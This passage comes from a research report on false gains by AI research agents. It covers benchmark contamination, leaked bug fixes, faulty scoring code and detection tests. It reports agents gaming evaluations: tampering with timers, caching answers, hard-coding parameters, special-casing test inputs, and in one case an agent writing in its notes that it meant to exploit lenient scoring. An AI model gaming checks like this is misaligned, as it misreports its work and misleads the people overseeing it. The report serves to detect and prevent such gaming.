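Contamination also affected results that set no record, which a review triggered by large gains would not have examined. On SQuAD, a reading test, the agent used a model trained on a later version of the benchmark that contains the original. On the arithmetic test SVAMP, the agent's chosen model had probably been trained on overlapping data, but it scored 93.7%, below the record of 94.2%.

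### Where legitimate transfer ends

Under the 2012 definition, leakage depends on whether information would be available when the model is actually used. General knowledge of English would be, so it is legitimate, whereas memorized test answers are useless on new questions. The SICK models are probably acceptable by this standard, because they should also do well on new pairs of sentences.

Whether the agent deserves credit for the gain is a separate question. *AgentGA* addresses it by giving the competing systems the same base model, so that both start with the same prior knowledge. This may not completely cancel the effect of that knowledge. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a longer search could give a model more chances to recall a published solution. They also mention an argument for letting agents use all public knowledge. On this view, an agent meant to improve on the state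 of the art should read the winning solutions first, as a human researcher would.

Researchers have looked for signs that agents copy. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares an agent's code with 1,350 human solutions to 30 Kaggle contests. A similarity checker flagged none of the 924,750 pairs. *MLE-STAR* (2025) used a language model to compare an agent's solutions with top contest discussions, and the model judged all 75 pairs sufficiently different. The first check is good evidence against copied code, but an agent could still reuse an idea in new code.

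Transfer can also be real but narrow. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not seen. Training on paraphrases raised accuracy as much as training on exact copies, but training on similar text that did not pose the same problems barely helped. Scores on another mystery-solving test stayed flat, so the model had apparently learned how to answer MuSR questions without becoming better at solving mysteries. The flat scores are weak evidence, though, because Olmo 3 scored little better than chance on that test before the training.

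The team estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples paraphrase a test question. Even at that rate, the paraphrases raised scores on unseen MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points. Deliberate copying can have a similar effect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on data with three added copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3%, against 42.5% for a model trained on clean data. A supervisor could easily mistake a gain of that size for the effect of a better method.

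### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for memorised test questions in four base models, which have been through pretraining but no later training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, disabled the usual stopping rule so that the model kept writing after its answer, and compared the extra text with the rest of the test. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer, without having seen it in the input.

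Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE averaged 85.2 and DeepSeek 78.0. A research agent that switched from DeepSeek to ERNIE would have seen a believable gain of about 7 points. When the researchers marked every leaked answer wrong, ERNIE fell to 68.6, the lowest score of the four models, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points.

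This adjustment probably exaggerates the effect, because a model may also be able to solve a question it has memorised. In the published figures, ERNIE answered about 92% of the leaked GSM8K questions correctly and 87% of the rest. On OpenBookQA, it answered 99% and 97% correctly, respectively. If the two groups were equally difficult and the remaining questions were new to the model, memorisation added about 5 points on GSM8K and 1 on OpenBookQA, whereas the adjustment removes 74 and 84 points. The true effect could be anywhere in between, since the strict matching rule misses questions that a model has memorised imperfectly.

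Later training can also expose a model to hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for command-line agents, is to harmonise a melody for four voices, but its instructions give no vocal ranges. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. An automatic judge found signs of such unstated rules in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor.

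### Newly written tests

A model that recites a test question must have seen it in training, but its score may not depend on that exposure. Researchers measure the dependence by writing new questions that match the old ones and comparing the scores. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, a set of arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K. Some model families did worse on the new problems, but many of the strongest models scored only slightly lower.

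The comparison works only if the new questions are as easy as the old ones. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from a coding benchmark called DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Reliance on familiar tasks may explain these drops, but some of the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

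Comparing a model's scores on two tests is less reliable evidence of contamination when the tests aren't matched for difficulty. VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, and suggested that contamination might partly explain the gap. But DeepSWE could simply be much harder.

Changing only the names in a problem keeps its difficulty nearly constant. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) describes a test that replaced words in ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, such as "animal" with "angel". Falcon3 10B did significantly worse on the new version, while Phi4, Gemma3 12B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. With one style of prompt, Gemini's accuracy rose from 89.7% to 99.3%. Contamination can't explain a rise, so scores on this test evidently change by several points for other reasons.

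Researchers can also hide one option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three leading models guessed the missing option much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the missing options in the new questions, perhaps because the options followed a pattern.

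### Answers without the computation

Some tasks require a calculation that no model could do from memory. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used this fact to estimate contamination. It gave agents the data for 20 published astrophysics papers, along with the papers themselves with the results masked, and asked them to reproduce 111 results. Seven models scored 14% to 22% on average.

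The researchers then took away the tools for running code and required a best guess for every task. The models got between 1.8% and 8.3% right. Ye and colleagues concluded that leakage was not a concern, though they warned that the true rate could be higher. Their conclusion seems safer for GPT-5, which guessed about 2% of the answers correctly and scored 18% with its tools, than for OpenAI's o3, which guessed about 8% correctly and scored 16%. Recall or good guessing might account for up to half of o3's score.

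When the published values in the papers were left unmasked, some agents copied them, often after several failed attempts at the real calculation, and scored at least 15% to 20% higher.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* applies similar reasoning to Kaggle contests. A model that had memorised a winning solution should be able to write it out at once and gain little from hours of experiments, but the paper reports the opposite. This is weaker evidence against memorisation than the astrophysics test, because a model might remember the right idea and still need many attempts to make the code work.

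### Bug fixes left in the workspace

An agent can also find the answers while it works. This is common in tests built from real software bugs, because the fixes are public. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. An agent receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must identify the faulty lines.

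The code came with its version history, which at first included commits (saved changes) made after the bug was reported. Jiang and colleagues scanned each agent's visible reasoning, commands and results for the bug's original identifier. They flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts (28.3%). After they removed the later commits, they flagged 4 of 360 (1.1%).

A flag shows only that the identifier appeared somewhere, not that the agent used the fix. The rate also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.3-Codex had a flag rate of only 2.2% with the later commits still in place, so a test of that model alone could have missed the problem.

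Removing the commits does not stop a model from recalling a fix that was in its training data. To test for such recall, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, without the code, 66 bug reports that did not name the faulty file or function. The model named 21% of the faulty functions on average. When the researchers added the bug's identifier, which should help a model recall the published fix, it named 17%. With access to the code, it named 47%. The model therefore seems to have relied mainly on reading the code, though the researchers do not rule out some memorisation.

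SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs from public software projects, has had both problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A conference poster by Zheng, Lin and colleagues quotes one of the post's examples, in which Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the task and its reference fix.

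Agents still looked up fixes on the newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. The model's score dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access.

### Before and after the training cutoff

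A model can't have memorised a question published after its training data ends. Researchers can therefore compare its scores on questions from before and after that cutoff date. If the newer questions are harder, the score will fall without any contamination. A second model whose training ended before either set appeared can correct for this:

estimated contamination = (A_old − A_new) − (B_old − B_new)

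Model A is the one under suspicion, and its training cutoff falls between the dates of the old and new question sets. Model B is the older model. Suppose A scores 70% on the old questions and 55% on the new ones, while B scores 60% and 52%. A's score drops by 15 points and B's by 8, so contamination may have added about 7 points to A's score on the old questions. This estimate assumes that the change in difficulty affects both models equally.

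Jiang and colleagues tried a looser version of the cutoff comparison. If models remembered old bugs, they should score higher on bugs that had been public for longer. Across 13 models, the correlation between a bug's age and the model's score was close to zero, ranging from −0.11 to 0.06. But the test didn't separate bugs from before a model's training cutoff from those after it, so a model that had seen all of them could produce the same result.

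### Matched controls

When no newer questions exist, researchers can compare a benchmark with similar material outside it. Yang, Qin and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (October 2026). They paired each of 199 bugs with another public bug from the same software project. The two fixes were at most a year apart, the number of files they changed differed by at most one, and their descriptions were similar in length.

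A model had to name up to three files that a bug's fix might have changed, using only the project's name and the bug's description. The description already named the file for 31.7% of the bugs in the benchmark and 28.6% of the controls. The researchers removed every pair in which either description gave away the answer, and one more pair because both bugs concerned the same issue, which left 100 pairs.

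GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark bugs and 61% of the controls. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 points, so the difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 64% and 57%, and the interval for its difference also included zero. If the true gap is 10 points, a study would need roughly 350 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if results within a project tend to be alike.

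Even a clear gap would have been hard to interpret. The benchmark's creators selected bugs with clear descriptions, which could raise scores even without contamination. The controls were also public and older than GPT-4.1's cutoff, so the model may have memorised some of them, which would hide contamination.

A second test asked the models to reproduce part of the fix. The researchers checked their scoring program by reading a sample of answers. Five answers reproduced the fix, but the program had identified only one of them, so the researchers drew no conclusion from its scores.

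Yang and colleagues also examined nine benchmark setups on a public leaderboard for agents. For each setup, they considered whether answers could reach a model through training, retrieval during the test, or the harness. They could not rule out any of the 27 combinations of setup and route. They confirmed leaks in four setups, all through the harness. Nobody had the records needed to determine whether models had seen the answers in training for any of the nine setups.

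### Models that lose little on fresh tests

Several models kept nearly all of their scores in these checks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points even when every leaked answer counted as wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no worse on logic problems with new names. A test being public is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a high score on it. A supervisor has to check each model on the specific test, and an agent that swaps one pretrained model for another needs to run both on the fresh questions to see whether the gain remains.

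A small loss is good evidence against memorised answers, but weaker evidence that the model has the ability the test is meant to measure. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, training on half of MuSR raised scores on the other half just as much. New questions in the same style would probably have shown the same improvement, and a supervisor would have concluded that the gain was real. To detect such a narrow gain, the supervisor needs a different test of the same skill, on which the original model already scores well above chance.

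## Faulty scoring code and the searches that select for it

Faulty scoring code can produce a false score even when the model had no access to the test. Research agents may run this code hundreds of times and keep the result with the best score, so a fault that affects only a few experiments can determine which result they keep.

### Bugs, lenient rules and gaming

A bug is a mistake, such as the label mismatch that produced a log-loss of zero. A lenient rule works as designed but gives credit for results that don't do the task. Gaming occurs when an agent exploits either one to raise its score.

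The score alone rarely shows whether a speedup is real or what error produced it. Suppose PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds to do a calculation and the harness times an agent's replacement at 0.1 milliseconds, a speedup of 100×. The replacement may really be that fast. The harness may also have a bug that stops the timer before the graphics processor has finished. The correctness check may use inputs so simple that a program can skip most of the work and still pass. Or the agent may have written a program that stores the right answer during an untimed run and returns it during the timed one.

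A supervisor who finds a bug has to fix it and rerun every experiment that used the faulty code, including the baseline. If the agent gamed the score deliberately, the supervisor also has reason to recheck its other results, because the agent may have exploited different weaknesses in those experiments.

Intent can be hard to establish even from the code. Lin and colleagues describe a GPU kernel that computed its result while the harness checked the answer but did almost nothing in the timed runs that followed. They class this as a sophisticated exploit, but the kernel skipped the work because one software library had not passed a setting on to another, an omission a programmer could easily overlook.

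### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that writes GPU kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translate PyTorch code into a kernel and a test harness compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's. The system then shows the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for faster ones. It also keeps an archive of successful kernels to use as examples on other tasks.

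Lange and colleagues tested the system on the 250 tasks in KernelBench. It matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of them, with a median speedup of 1.52× on those tasks. They reported speedups of at least 50× for a few operations. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that speedups reached 10 to 100×.

*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that, before the announcement, Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had cheated by reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

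Users of the social network X soon tested the published kernels. One kernel with a reported speedup of 150× was about three times slower than PyTorch. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* mentions the slowdown and quotes Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, who blamed a subtle mistake in the code.

Another user exposed the fault by reversing the order of the harness, which ran PyTorch first and the new kernel second. When the kernel ran first, it failed the correctness check. It had apparently been passing because PyTorch's answer was still in the memory where the kernel should have written its own.

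By four days after the date on the paper, Sakana had admitted the problem. In a statement that Halfacree quotes, the company said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had strengthened the harness and promised to revise the paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia article, reports that Ha expected the true improvement to be closer to 10–100%.

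The search could have produced this result without any intent to cheat. A kernel that skips most of its work by mistake runs very fast. If it passes the correctness check, the system keeps it and gives it to the language models as an example to improve on, whether or not any of them can identify why it scores so well.

The median speedup of 1.52× would not have raised suspicion, because it lies within the range Ha later gave. The extreme speedups were better warning signs, although some may have been real. Halfacree lists one of about 57× for multiplying a diagonal matrix by another matrix. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, so the multiplication only scales each row of the other matrix. For two 4096 × 4096 matrices, that takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with 137 billion operations for the full calculation. A kernel that uses this shortcut could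 easily be dozens of times faster than code that doesn't.

### How often agents game kernel benchmarks

More recent benchmarks show roughly how common the problem is. Lin and colleagues ran NVIDIA's own kernel-writing agent on SOL-ExecBench and rejected 589 of its submissions, or 14.5%.

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less numerical precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
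| Tampered with the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hid work from the timer | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored an answer and reused it | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

Reduced precision is the mildest of these, and Lin and colleagues permit it when the output is still accurate enough. Without those cases, the rejection rate is about 8%. Reduced precision can speed up a kernel only as far as the hardware's faster arithmetic allows, but a program that tampers with the timer can report almost any time. A supervisor who checked only enormous speedups would probably miss many of the 259.

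The true rate of gaming may be higher than 14.5%. Automatic checks and a language model's review of the code flagged these submissions, and both can miss cases. Before measuring the rate, Lin and colleagues had also removed problems whose wording the agent could exploit.

In another benchmark, GSO, models try to speed up real software projects. A model succeeds if its changes keep the software correct and achieve at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. According to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, up to 30% of a model's attempts gamed this benchmark in ways the correctness tests did not catch.

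### Speedups above 1,000×

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one false speedup of this size and one that the team considers real. The team, from the Chinese company Intellifusion, had coding agents write three kernels for running large language models.

One of the three handles a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of the model's many specialised subnetworks. Early versions sometimes appeared to be more than 1,000 times faster than the PyTorch code. The harness reused the same inputs in every timed run, and an agent had added code that recognised those inputs and returned a stored answer. Luo and colleagues then banned such shortcuts in the agents' instructions, and the final speedup was 92.68×.

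Another kernel selects the 2,048 most relevant tokens in a text, and its final speedup was 1,101×. Much of this speedup came from short texts. If a text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, they all qualify, so the kernel can skip scoring them, while the PyTorch code scored them anyway. This applied to 69 of the 128 test cases, where the speedups ranged from 477× to 5,366×. On longer texts, they ranged from 107× to 756×.

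The choice of baseline also made these figures look larger. The baseline was the PyTorch code that defines what each kernel should do, which nobody had tuned for speed. FlashInfer, a library of optimised kernels, was 52 times faster than that code at selecting tokens and 47 times faster on the mixture-of-experts layer. Measured against FlashInfer, the agents' kernels were about 21 times as fast at selecting tokens and about twice as fast on the mixture-of-experts layer. In a contest's official test, the mixture-of-experts kernel's lead was 1.71×.

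A 21-fold lead over an optimised library is still unusual. The humans on the team did not review the kernel code, so the evidence that the speedup is real comes from the benchmark's correctness tests and the rules against caching.

### Re-testing claimed speedups

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later tested seven leading models on KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana used, under both the usual rules and stricter ones. Each model had five attempts at each problem, and the fastest correct kernel counted. GPT-5.5 had the best average speedup under the usual rules, 1.43×. Under the stricter rules its average fell to 0.88×, which is slower than PyTorch, and none of the other models did better.

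One of the stricter rules changed the baseline, which usually runs PyTorch without TF32, a setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on modern NVIDIA processors by rounding numbers slightly. Even with accurate timings, a kernel that used this faster arithmetic could look much faster than PyTorch when it only matched the speed most users could already get by adding one line of code.

The other change was a wider set of test inputs. The usual correctness check draws random numbers between 0 and 1. One problem requires a kernel that computes ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the exact dimensions used in the test. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel passed, with a reported speedup of 374×. It computed ReLU correctly for inputs of any other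 dimensions, which makes an accident unlikely.

Zhang and colleagues reran each kernel with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 exposed the most failures. They kept the input dimensions fixed because tuning a kernel for a particular input size is a legitimate way to make it faster, and because a check at other dimensions would miss a shortcut that works only at the test's dimensions.

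The two changes mattered for different problems. On single operations, the wider tests lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the faster baseline then lowered it to 0.90×. On chains of operations, the faster baseline lowered it from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the wider tests then lowered it only slightly, to 0.85×. Across the whole benchmark, the baseline alone affected 21.2% of problems, the tests alone 11.6%, and both together 2.4%, so a supervisor looking only for cheating would have missed most of the inflation.

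Some of the models' ability was real. When Zhang and colleagues switched to BF16, a number format that PyTorch automatically runs on the fast hardware, GPT-5.5 still achieved a 1.63× speedup on chains of operations.

The type of average also affects how much one false speedup can distort the result. Suppose 99 kernels run exactly as fast as PyTorch and one has a false speedup of 374×. The ordinary average is 4.7×, although the median is 1×. Zhang and colleagues use the geometric mean, the hundredth root of the product of all 100 speedups, which would be 1.06× here.

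*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a system that learns to write kernels by reinforcement learning. The paper reports an average speedup of 3.85× on one type of processor and a median of 1.32×, so a minority of large speedups must be raising the average. They may all be real, but an error in one of them would distort the average more than an error in a smaller speedup.

### How a search turns rare bugs into common winners

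An occasional bug does limited harm if someone runs a single experiment. In a long search, it can become the most likely source of the final result. If each of N candidates independently has probability p of a bug that inflates its score, then:

probability of at least one inflated score = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each candidate has a 1% chance of a fault that inflates its score, the probability that at least one candidate is faulty is 63% for 100 candidates and 95% for 300. If the inflated score beats every correct one, the search will report it as the best, so most searches of these sizes will end with a faulty result.

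Luck also biases the winner's score upward, even when the scoring code is correct. Suppose all N candidates are equally good and their scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The expected gap between the best score and the average grows with N but never exceeds σ√(2 ln N). The table compares this selection effect with faulty scoring code.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one inflated score, if 1% have the bug | Expected lead of the best honest score over the average |
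|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 63% | 2.5σ |
| 300 | 95% | 2.9σ |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3.2σ |

If σ is 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, luck should give the best of 100 equally good candidates a lead of about 0.5 points. Tripling the number of candidates adds less than 0.1 points to that lead, and the chance that any of the 300 leads by a full point is about 1 in 12,000. A supervisor who knows σ and N can therefore rule out luck as the cause of a large gain. A bug, however, can raise a score all the way to the highest value the harness can report.

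When a bug inflates a candidate's score only slightly, a bug-free candidate will often score higher by chance. Suppose one of 100 equally good candidates has a bug that adds 2σ to its score. It will have the highest score about 32% of the time. If the bug adds 5σ, this rises to about 99%. The search therefore favours the bugs that inflate scores most, which is one reason to expect errors among the largest gains.

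If the candidates are independent, searching longer does not change the probability that a gain of a given size is false, because each additional candidate adds a chance of a real advance as well as a chance of a bug. In the earlier example with fat-tailed real gains, a 3-point gain has a 15% probability of being false whether it comes from a single experiment or is the best of 300. But the supervisor of a long search will see large gains, including false ones, much more often.

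In practice, candidates are rarely independent, because most searches build new ones from the best so far and can copy its bugs. AIRA2 spreads its choice of parents more widely, picking the candidate ranked r out of N with a probability proportional to (N − r + 1)⁵. In a population of 100, the top candidate still has about a 6% chance of becoming the next parent, compared with 1% if the choice were random.

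*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of agent runs on GPU kernels and algorithms. It identifies a central failure of such systems, in which the agent improves a proxy for the real goal while its performance on the goal itself stays the same or gets worse.

### AIRA2's hidden evaluation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured how much worse AIRA2's search performs when agents score their own work. On 30 Kaggle contests, they compared the usual system, which uses fixed splits, hidden answers and separate scoring code, to a version in which the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores.

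Hambardzumyan and colleagues mainly measured percentile rank. For an agent that would have placed Rth among N entries, this is 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1), so first place scores 100 and last place scores 0. They report that fixed, hidden evaluation raised the score by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. The differences calculated from their table of full results are slightly larger, at 15.0 and 19.7.

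The version with fixed evaluation improved from 71.8 to 76.0 between those two times. The version that relied on the agents' own scores did not improve, going from 56.8 to 56.3 after two more days of computing on eight processors.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the decline in agents' performance during long searches to noise in the evaluation, whereas earlier researchers had blamed overfitting, or gradual adaptation to the validation data. Candidates' results on the separate test set kept rising, when overfitting to the fixed search data should eventually have lowered them. It also made little difference whether the system picked its final candidate using the search data or data not used in the search.

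Scoring all candidates on the same data also removes some of the noise from comparisons. If two scores have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is s√(2(1 − ρ)). When agents choose separate random splits, ρ may be close to zero, which gives 1.41s. When both candidates are scored on the same examples, a difficult batch lowers both scores. If that raises ρ to 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.45s. A worse candidate is then much less likely to outscore a better one by luck.

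The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from this. It changed the splits, whether the answers were hidden and who controlled the scoring code at the same time, so some of the 13 to 18 points may have come from preventing bugs or gaming. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use "evaluation noise" for both lucky splits and spurious successes. They also expect that true overfitting could become a problem as searches get longer.

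Older evidence from human competitors also suggests that reusing a hidden test set does less harm than many researchers feared. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 Kaggle contests. Entrants could repeatedly check their scores on one part of the hidden test data and adjust their models in response, while Kaggle used another part to decide the final ranking. Overfitting to the first part should have made scores noticeably lower on the second, but they found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

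Like AIRA2's hidden evaluation, those Kaggle contests scored every entry on the same examples, with code that the entrants could not edit. Kaggle also limits how many entries a team can submit each day, whereas an agent may score hundreds of candidates in a night. Comparing the public and final scores could not reveal faults that affected both parts of the test data equally. A leak like the one in the Santander contest can raise both scores together, so they may agree even though both are inflated.

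### False improvements in the Infinity Machine

In *Infinity Machine* (October 2026), Santhanalakshmi Ganesan counted how many of another research agent's apparent improvements came from flawed scoring. The system worked on problems in fields such as quantum computing, machine learning and astronomy. In each run, an agent received an earlier solution, called the parent, and had up to about an hour to improve it.

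Across 104 runs, 39 beat their parent's score, 58 matched it, two did worse and five produced no valid solution. Eight of the 39 improvements came wholly or partly from flawed scoring. These eight made up 8% of all runs but 21% of the apparent improvements. The 8% is a minimum for the share of runs with flawed scoring, because the same code also scored some runs that did not improve. The 21% is a rough estimate, because it is based on only 39 improvements from a single system.

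Three of the eight were plain gaming. In one task, agents had to build the smallest transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that could add two ten-digit numbers. An agent found a design with five parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Two and a half minutes into the next session, agents reported a design with one. They had written the other four numbers into the program as constants, which the scoring code did not count. Under a stricter count, the design had five parameters again.

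The third case involved a quantum error-correcting code. The scoring formula gave partial credit for near misses, and a near miss at size 25 outscored a confirmed code of size 24.

The other five improvements came from a search for planets in data from NASA's TESS telescope. Agents looked for the small dips in a star's brightness when a planet passes in front of it. At first they submitted dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a star can't lose more than 100% of its light. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan added physical limits to the scoring program. An agent then submitted 240 one-off dips and 39 pairs after writing in its notebook that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events and duo transits", which is unusually direct evidence of deliberate gaming.

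A later version of the planet-scoring program had a bug that made it accept signals that appeared in only one period of observation, which real planets would not produce. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan found the bug and does not count it as gaming. The same task had now rewarded false planets because of lenient rules, an agent's deliberate choices and this bug.

In the system's autonomous mode, agents also choose the problem and write the scoring program. One agent set out to improve a type of error-correcting code and gave the existing record as 215 codewords. A second agent, assigned to audit the task, found published codes with up to 223. Without that audit, the system could have rediscovered a published result and reported it as a new record, even though its scoring program counted codewords correctly.

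Another autonomous run had a scoring fault that every automatic check missed. The task was to find a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. Fewer comparisons are better, and the best known network for 31 items uses 180. The agent that wrote the task reversed the scoring range, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the best known network scored 0.455.

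The checks had confirmed that the program accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, including 23 attempts to fool it, but not that it gave better networks higher scores. No agent in that run beat the record. If one had found a network with 179 comparisons, it would have scored 0.364, and the system would have treated it as a regression and left it out of the final report.

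## Tests that separate a real gain from an error

A supervisor who doubts a large gain can remove something the method needs, such as correct training labels, and check that the gain disappears. The supervisor can also change something the method should not depend on, such as the random seed, and check that the gain remains. Both kinds of check are necessary. A scoring function that returns 0.0, a perfect score, for any prediction will still return it with new seeds, a new split and new data, so the gain will pass every check of the second kind. To expose the error, the supervisor needs either a test in which the score should get worse or a second, separately written scoring program.

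### Scoring a constant or random predictor

The easiest test replaces all the model's predictions with the same guess and runs them through the same scoring code. If the code is correct, the result should match a score calculated in advance.

| Metric | Fixed guess | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The most common class | That class's share of the test set |
| AUC | Any single value | 0.5 |
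| Log-loss | Equal probabilities for K classes | ln K |
| F1 | Always positive | 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of positive cases |

In the chatbot contest, the expected score was ln 3, or about 1.10. The faulty function would have returned 0.0, and the test would have taken seconds.

A detector that ignores its input can still have a high F1 score. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the model finds. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security product for language models, calculates that flagging every input would give an F1 of 84.44% on its test data, which implies that about 73% of the test cases were positive. Someone who assumed that guessing scores 50% would mistake 84% for a good result.

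When the agent's output is a program, the equivalent test is to submit a program that does no useful work. KernelBench accepted a kernel that returned its input unchanged as a correct version of ReLU, and submitting such a kernel on purpose would have exposed the flaw in its correctness check. In Sakana's harness, a kernel that wrote no output would probably have passed, because PyTorch's answer was still in memory.

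A constant predictor learns nothing from the training data and uses no pretrained model, so this test can't detect leakage or contamination. It also misses gaming inside the agent's own solution, such as tampering with the timer.

### Training on shuffled labels

In this test, the experimenter randomly reassigns the labels among the rows and reruns the whole experiment. The features no longer carry any information about the labels, so an experiment without errors should score at chance. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow that helps scientists who don't program use published AI models, suggests the test when a score is higher than expected. If the AUC stays well above 0.5, the cause may be leakage or an error in the training or evaluation code. The faulty log-loss function would also have failed this test, because it would still have returned 0.0.

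In a label-shuffling test, the labels have to be shuffled before the first step that uses them. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a teaching example with 60 random labels and 10,000 features of pure noise. Choosing the features before splitting the data gives 56 correct predictions out of 60, or 93.3%. Choosing them inside each training fold gives 31, or 51.7%. The accuracy of guessing on 60 rows has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, so one shuffled run can expose an error this large. But if an agent kept the features it had chosen with the real labels and shuffled only afterwards, the score would fall to chance and the agent would miss the leak.

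The test also misses leaks that are already stored in the data. In the loan example, the number of late-payment reminders stays with each loan while the labels move to other loans, so the column no longer predicts the label and the experiment looks clean. The test misses contamination too, because answers that a model has memorised no longer match the shuffled labels. If several rows come from one patient, the experimenter should give them all the same shuffled label. A model that recognises patients from the training set will then still score above chance, which reveals the overlap.

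A faster version skips the retraining and compares the model's existing predictions with shuffled labels. *Gate AI* reports that this lowered the AUC to 0.51 and the F1 to 84.44%, and treats the result as evidence against one form of leakage. But predictions copied from leaked answers would also stop matching once the answers were shuffled, so the faster version mainly tests the scoring code.

Korkmaz (2026) describes *bioLeak*, a software package for finding leakage in biomedical research, and explains that a gap between the real score and the scores on shuffled labels shows only that the predictions are related to the labels. That relationship may be genuine. In simulated data with nothing to learn, the fast version of this test detected three kinds of planted leak in 92% to 100% of cases. It also flagged 7.8% of clean data sets, when the rate should have been 5%. In data with a real pattern,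 it can flag a leak whether or not there is one.

Each full shuffle costs another training run. That is cheap for a small table of data and rarely affordable for a large language model.

### Searching for copies and leaked columns

Searching for exact copies of test rows in the training set takes seconds for most tables and would have exposed the 4,445 duplicates in SARCOS. Software such as *Deepchecks* (2022) includes this check. Near-copies are harder to find because someone has to decide how similar two records must be to count as a match. Baygin and colleagues also advise tracing edited or divided records back to their source, since two pieces of one recording can look quite different.

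Checking 10,000 test questions against a million training documents takes ten billion comparisons. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) assigned matching short codes to similar texts, so that only likely matches need a closer look. It compared 83 software-engineering benchmarks with the pretraining data of StarCoder, a coding model whose developers had published that data. Outsiders can't run such a search for many other models because the developers haven't published the data. Even with the data, a search for copies can miss paraphrases.

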